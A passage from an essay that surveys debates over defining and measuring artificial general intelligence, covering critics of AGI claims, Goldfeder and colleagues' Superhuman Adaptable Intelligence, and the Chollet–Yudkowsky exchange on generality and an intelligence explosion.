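Vannacci (2026) makes a different objection in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. Engineers know that a language model works by predicting the next word or part of a word, and Vannacci thinks this fully explains its behaviour, with no need to assume intelligence. Nobody has a comparable explanation of how people think.

But someone can know what a model was trained to predict without knowing how it worked out the rules of an unfamiliar game. Vannacci's standard also has the odd consequence that if neuroscientists completely explained the brain, people's behaviour would stop being evidence that they were intelligent.

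Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accept that models do well on benchmarks but deny that this amounts to flexibility. Their example is pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people, including photographs they had never seen. This was local generalisation, and nobody would infer from it that a pigeon could reason about people.

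In one reported experiment, language models and humans rated the reliability of news sources. The models often gave the same final ratings as the humans, but they tended to be confident when the evidence was thin or conflicting, while people were more cautious. This difference is visible in behaviour, so it is an argument for better behavioural tests, and not necessarily for examining the machine's internal workings.

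Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, but that is a forecast, and businesses can take a long time to make good use of a capable system. Astra's results on unfamiliar games also count against their claim that models are brittle in novel situations. Their point about reliability is better supported, because Claude Opus 4.8 completed only about a fifth of the long office tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

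Another commenter on Daily Nous, Daniel Story, complains that the meaning of AGI changes during the *Nature* argument. It begins as the ability to do almost everything people can do with their minds. But when critics point out that some of those things involve moving a body, Chen and his colleagues call that requirement biased towards humans. Story gives the example of an alien on the radio, which might be intelligent without meeting the original definition.

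*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the *Nature* article, suggests that the question has no single answer because human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, and a model can have some at a human level and lack others. This seems to describe GPT-5's scores accurately. It also explains why people who agree about every score can disagree about whether to use the term "AGI".

### One result, three readings

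Suppose researchers give a machine and some people a hundred unfamiliar tasks, all of the kind that people do, and see how many each can learn in a week. The significance of the result depends on one's view of human intelligence:

| View of human intelligence | If the machine matches people | If it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| General within a human range (Chollet) | It is about as general as people over human tasks | It is less general than people over human tasks |
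| Specialised (LeCun, Goldfeder and colleagues) | It shares people's specialities, which isn't generality | Its specialities differ, and it may be better at other useful tasks |
| Without a fixed boundary (Hassabis, Deutsch) | It may share people's unlimited potential, or only imitate them well | It lacks time, memory, data or the potential itself |

People with any of these views could expect a machine that learned all hundred tasks to do well on another human task. They would disagree about a task unlike anything people do, such as recognising objects in scrambled pictures. For Chollet and LeCun, the hundred results are little evidence of how well the machine would do on such a task. Deutsch would expect the machine to be able to work it out eventually if it were a universal explainer.

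A few surprising failures would do little to settle whether machines are approaching general intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that even a very capable AI should sometimes fail at tasks that look easy, because its strengths differ from ours. It also argues that excellence on one type of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't justify assuming ability elsewhere. The hundred tasks would therefore need to be varied, and the pattern of failures would matter more than any single failure.

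### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to abandon the term AGI. They classify its definitions by whether a machine must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them, and by whether the tasks include everything, everything humans can do, or only the important tasks in either group. They argue that each definition is impossible to achieve, inconsistent or impossible to assess.

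Their replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which they define as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They propose measuring progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks.

This has an advantage over a checklist of skills because researchers can't test every skill, but they can choose new tasks and measure how long a system takes to learn them. SAI also includes useful work that a test based on what an educated adult can do would leave out, such as learning to control a chemical plant from thousands of simultaneous readings.

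Goldfeder and colleagues admit, however, that they haven't defined usefulness. They say it matters little to their argument whether the standard is economic value, social agreement or something else, but it matters a great deal to a test. A system that quickly learns to design drugs but not to comfort a bereaved person might come close to SAI by one standard and fall far short by another. Chollet's assessor has to make the same kind of choice, but does so openly.

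The scope is also unclear, because the definition covers any task humans can do, while the paper's summary covers only the important ones. Goldfeder and colleagues reject human performance as the standard for progress but still use it as the threshold that an SAI must pass.

Whether a program learns faster than a person also depends on whether speed is measured in days or in games played. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, took three days to teach itself to play Go better than any human, far less time than a person needs to learn the game well. But it played about 4.9 million games against itself in that time, while someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play fewer than 200,000.

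Chollet's measure deals with this by accounting for experience as well as priors. Goldfeder and colleagues mention efficiency under realistic resource limits, but SAI's main additions to Chollet's definition are a higher threshold and useful tasks outside the human range. SAI is a less precise measure of learning than Chollet's earlier one.

They make a more substantial claim when they argue for specialised systems, saying that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the one that folds our laundry. Training on several tasks can cause negative transfer, where learning one task makes a system worse at another. But training on varied data can also help, as it did with Black and colleagues' household robots.

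Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that one system could equal the specialists if it had specialised parts. Many large models already work this way, sending different inputs through different parts of the network. The owner of such a system would still have one machine that could both predict protein structures and fold laundry.

### Whether limits on people limit machines

Machines need not share the bounds of the human mind. LeCun's counting argument applies to every physical computer, but limits from human priors, memory or speed are particular to people. Scrambled pictures, for example, are no harder than normal ones for a fully connected network.

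Machines could still inherit some human limits. A model trained mostly on human writing learns from the questions people thought worth asking and the concepts they used to answer them. AlphaGo Zero shows that this isn't inevitable, at least in a game with exact rules, because it learned to play without any data from human games.

Chollet once drew a stronger conclusion from specialisation, writing in his 2017 essay that there was "no such thing as 'general' intelligence" and citing the no free lunch theorem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in reply that some learners can be more general than others even if none is best at everything.

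He illustrates this with ways of predicting coin tosses. One method always gives heads a 73 per cent chance, which is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession instead learns from the tosses. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss a probability of heads of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives a 5/6 probability of heads on the next toss. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives about two thirds. The rule can learn any fixed bias, but if the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, its estimate will only approach one third. A person soon notices the pattern and predicts every toss.

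A person can learn more kinds of sequence than Laplace's rule can, and Laplace's rule can learn more than the fixed guess can, even though none of them beats guessing when averaged over every possible sequence. This is a good answer to the claim that general intelligence doesn't exist even as a matter of degree. Chollet's own 2019 scale includes degrees of generality, and he said then that human learning efficiency need not be an upper limit for machines.

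### The argument about an intelligence explosion

In 2017, Chollet argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion. In this scenario, an AI slightly better than people at designing AI would design a better one, which would do the same, until machines far exceeded human ability.

One of Chollet's objections is that intelligence depends on a body and surroundings as well as a brain. He imagines putting a newborn human brain into an octopus and doubts that it would learn to use eight arms or survive for more than a few days. Yudkowsky replies that people could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, as they learn to fly aeroplanes. The Third Thumb experiment gives him some support, though one extra thumb is much easier to manage than eight arms.

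Chollet also points out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world, and concludes that their brains aren't what limits them. Yudkowsky answers that all human brains have nearly the same design, so we can learn little from differences between people about what another design could do. For example, even the cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but it didn't follow that humans couldn't reach the Moon.

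Even if all intelligence is specialised, as LeCun claims, that alone does not rule out an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's reply implies that an explosion requires only a machine that is very good at designing AI, and such a machine could be bad at cooking or conversation.

Chollet's argument about bottlenecks is more persuasive. He says that whenever one part of a self-improving system improves, another part starts to hold it back. In a 2019 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he called science the nearest existing thing to a self-improving superhuman AI, because it produces technology that helps scientists do more science. Yet he thinks science uses exponentially growing resources to make progress at a roughly constant rate. He cites work in which Michael Nielsen asked experts to rate the importance of past discoveries and found no acceleration.

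Yudkowsky largely agrees that recent science has not sped up, but blames how people organise it. He also objects that the world economy has grown exponentially despite its bottlenecks. Neither measure is ideal, because experts' ratings depend on how they compare discoveries from different periods, and economic output can grow without anyone understanding more about the world.

Even if Chollet is right that science progresses at a constant rate, that rate could still be fast. Suppose each advance takes twice as much research as the last, and the amount of research people do doubles every 20 years. They will make one advance every 20 years. If machines made the amount of research double every six months, there would be one advance every six months. Progress would still be constant in Chollet's sense, but 40 times as fast. An explosion would require the doubling time to keep shrinking.

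Yudkowsky accepts that bottlenecks would cancel out much of any gain. He imagines AI researchers thinking 1,000 times faster but still waiting for their experiments to run, and suggests that progress might then be only 50 times faster. He made that number up, and the two of them would need to measure how much AI research actually speeds up when the thinking gets faster but the experiments don't.

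### What would change a forecast

Hassabis and LeCun disagree sharply about whether people are general, but their forecasts differ much less. In February 2026 the Hindustan Times reported that Hassabis thought AGI might be five to ten years away, and that LeCun also thought it was years off. Goldfeder and colleagues quote Hassabis describing AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can do. LeCun would call that human-level intelligence, but neither man would need to change his forecast if they both used that term.

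Whether GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI is also partly a question of wording. ARC Prize defines AGI in one sentence as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans, and Astra typically needed fewer actions than people in the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize didn't call it AGI, because the games are so narrow. That fits Chollet's full definition, which includes a scope of tasks, but the one-sentence version omits the scope, so someone who read only that version could reasonably have expected ARC Prize to call Astra AGI.

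Some disagreements would remain whatever terms people used. Goldfeder and colleagues say that when a model writes one word at a time, its errors grow exponentially with the length of the output. If each word has a one in 1,000 chance of introducing a fatal mistake, the model has about a 37 per cent chance of writing 1,000 words without one. For 10,000 words, the chance is about one in 22,000.

That calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects them. A reasoning model can go back and correct a mistake, and Astra's long successful runs would be very surprising if the calculation were accurate for it. But if the chance of an uncorrected error stays high in week-long jobs, LeCun has good reason to expect progress from a different kind of model. Researchers can test this by making the jobs longer and measuring how quickly the success rate falls.

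They can also test whether a machine benefits from months of experience. One copy of a model could learn fifty new games in January and keep any notes or other changes it made. In March it would learn fifty more, alongside a copy that had missed the first fifty. If the experienced copy learned the new games faster, the model would have begun to overcome the weakness for which Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero. The result would matter to anyone considering giving the model a year's work, whether or not they regard people as generally intelligent.
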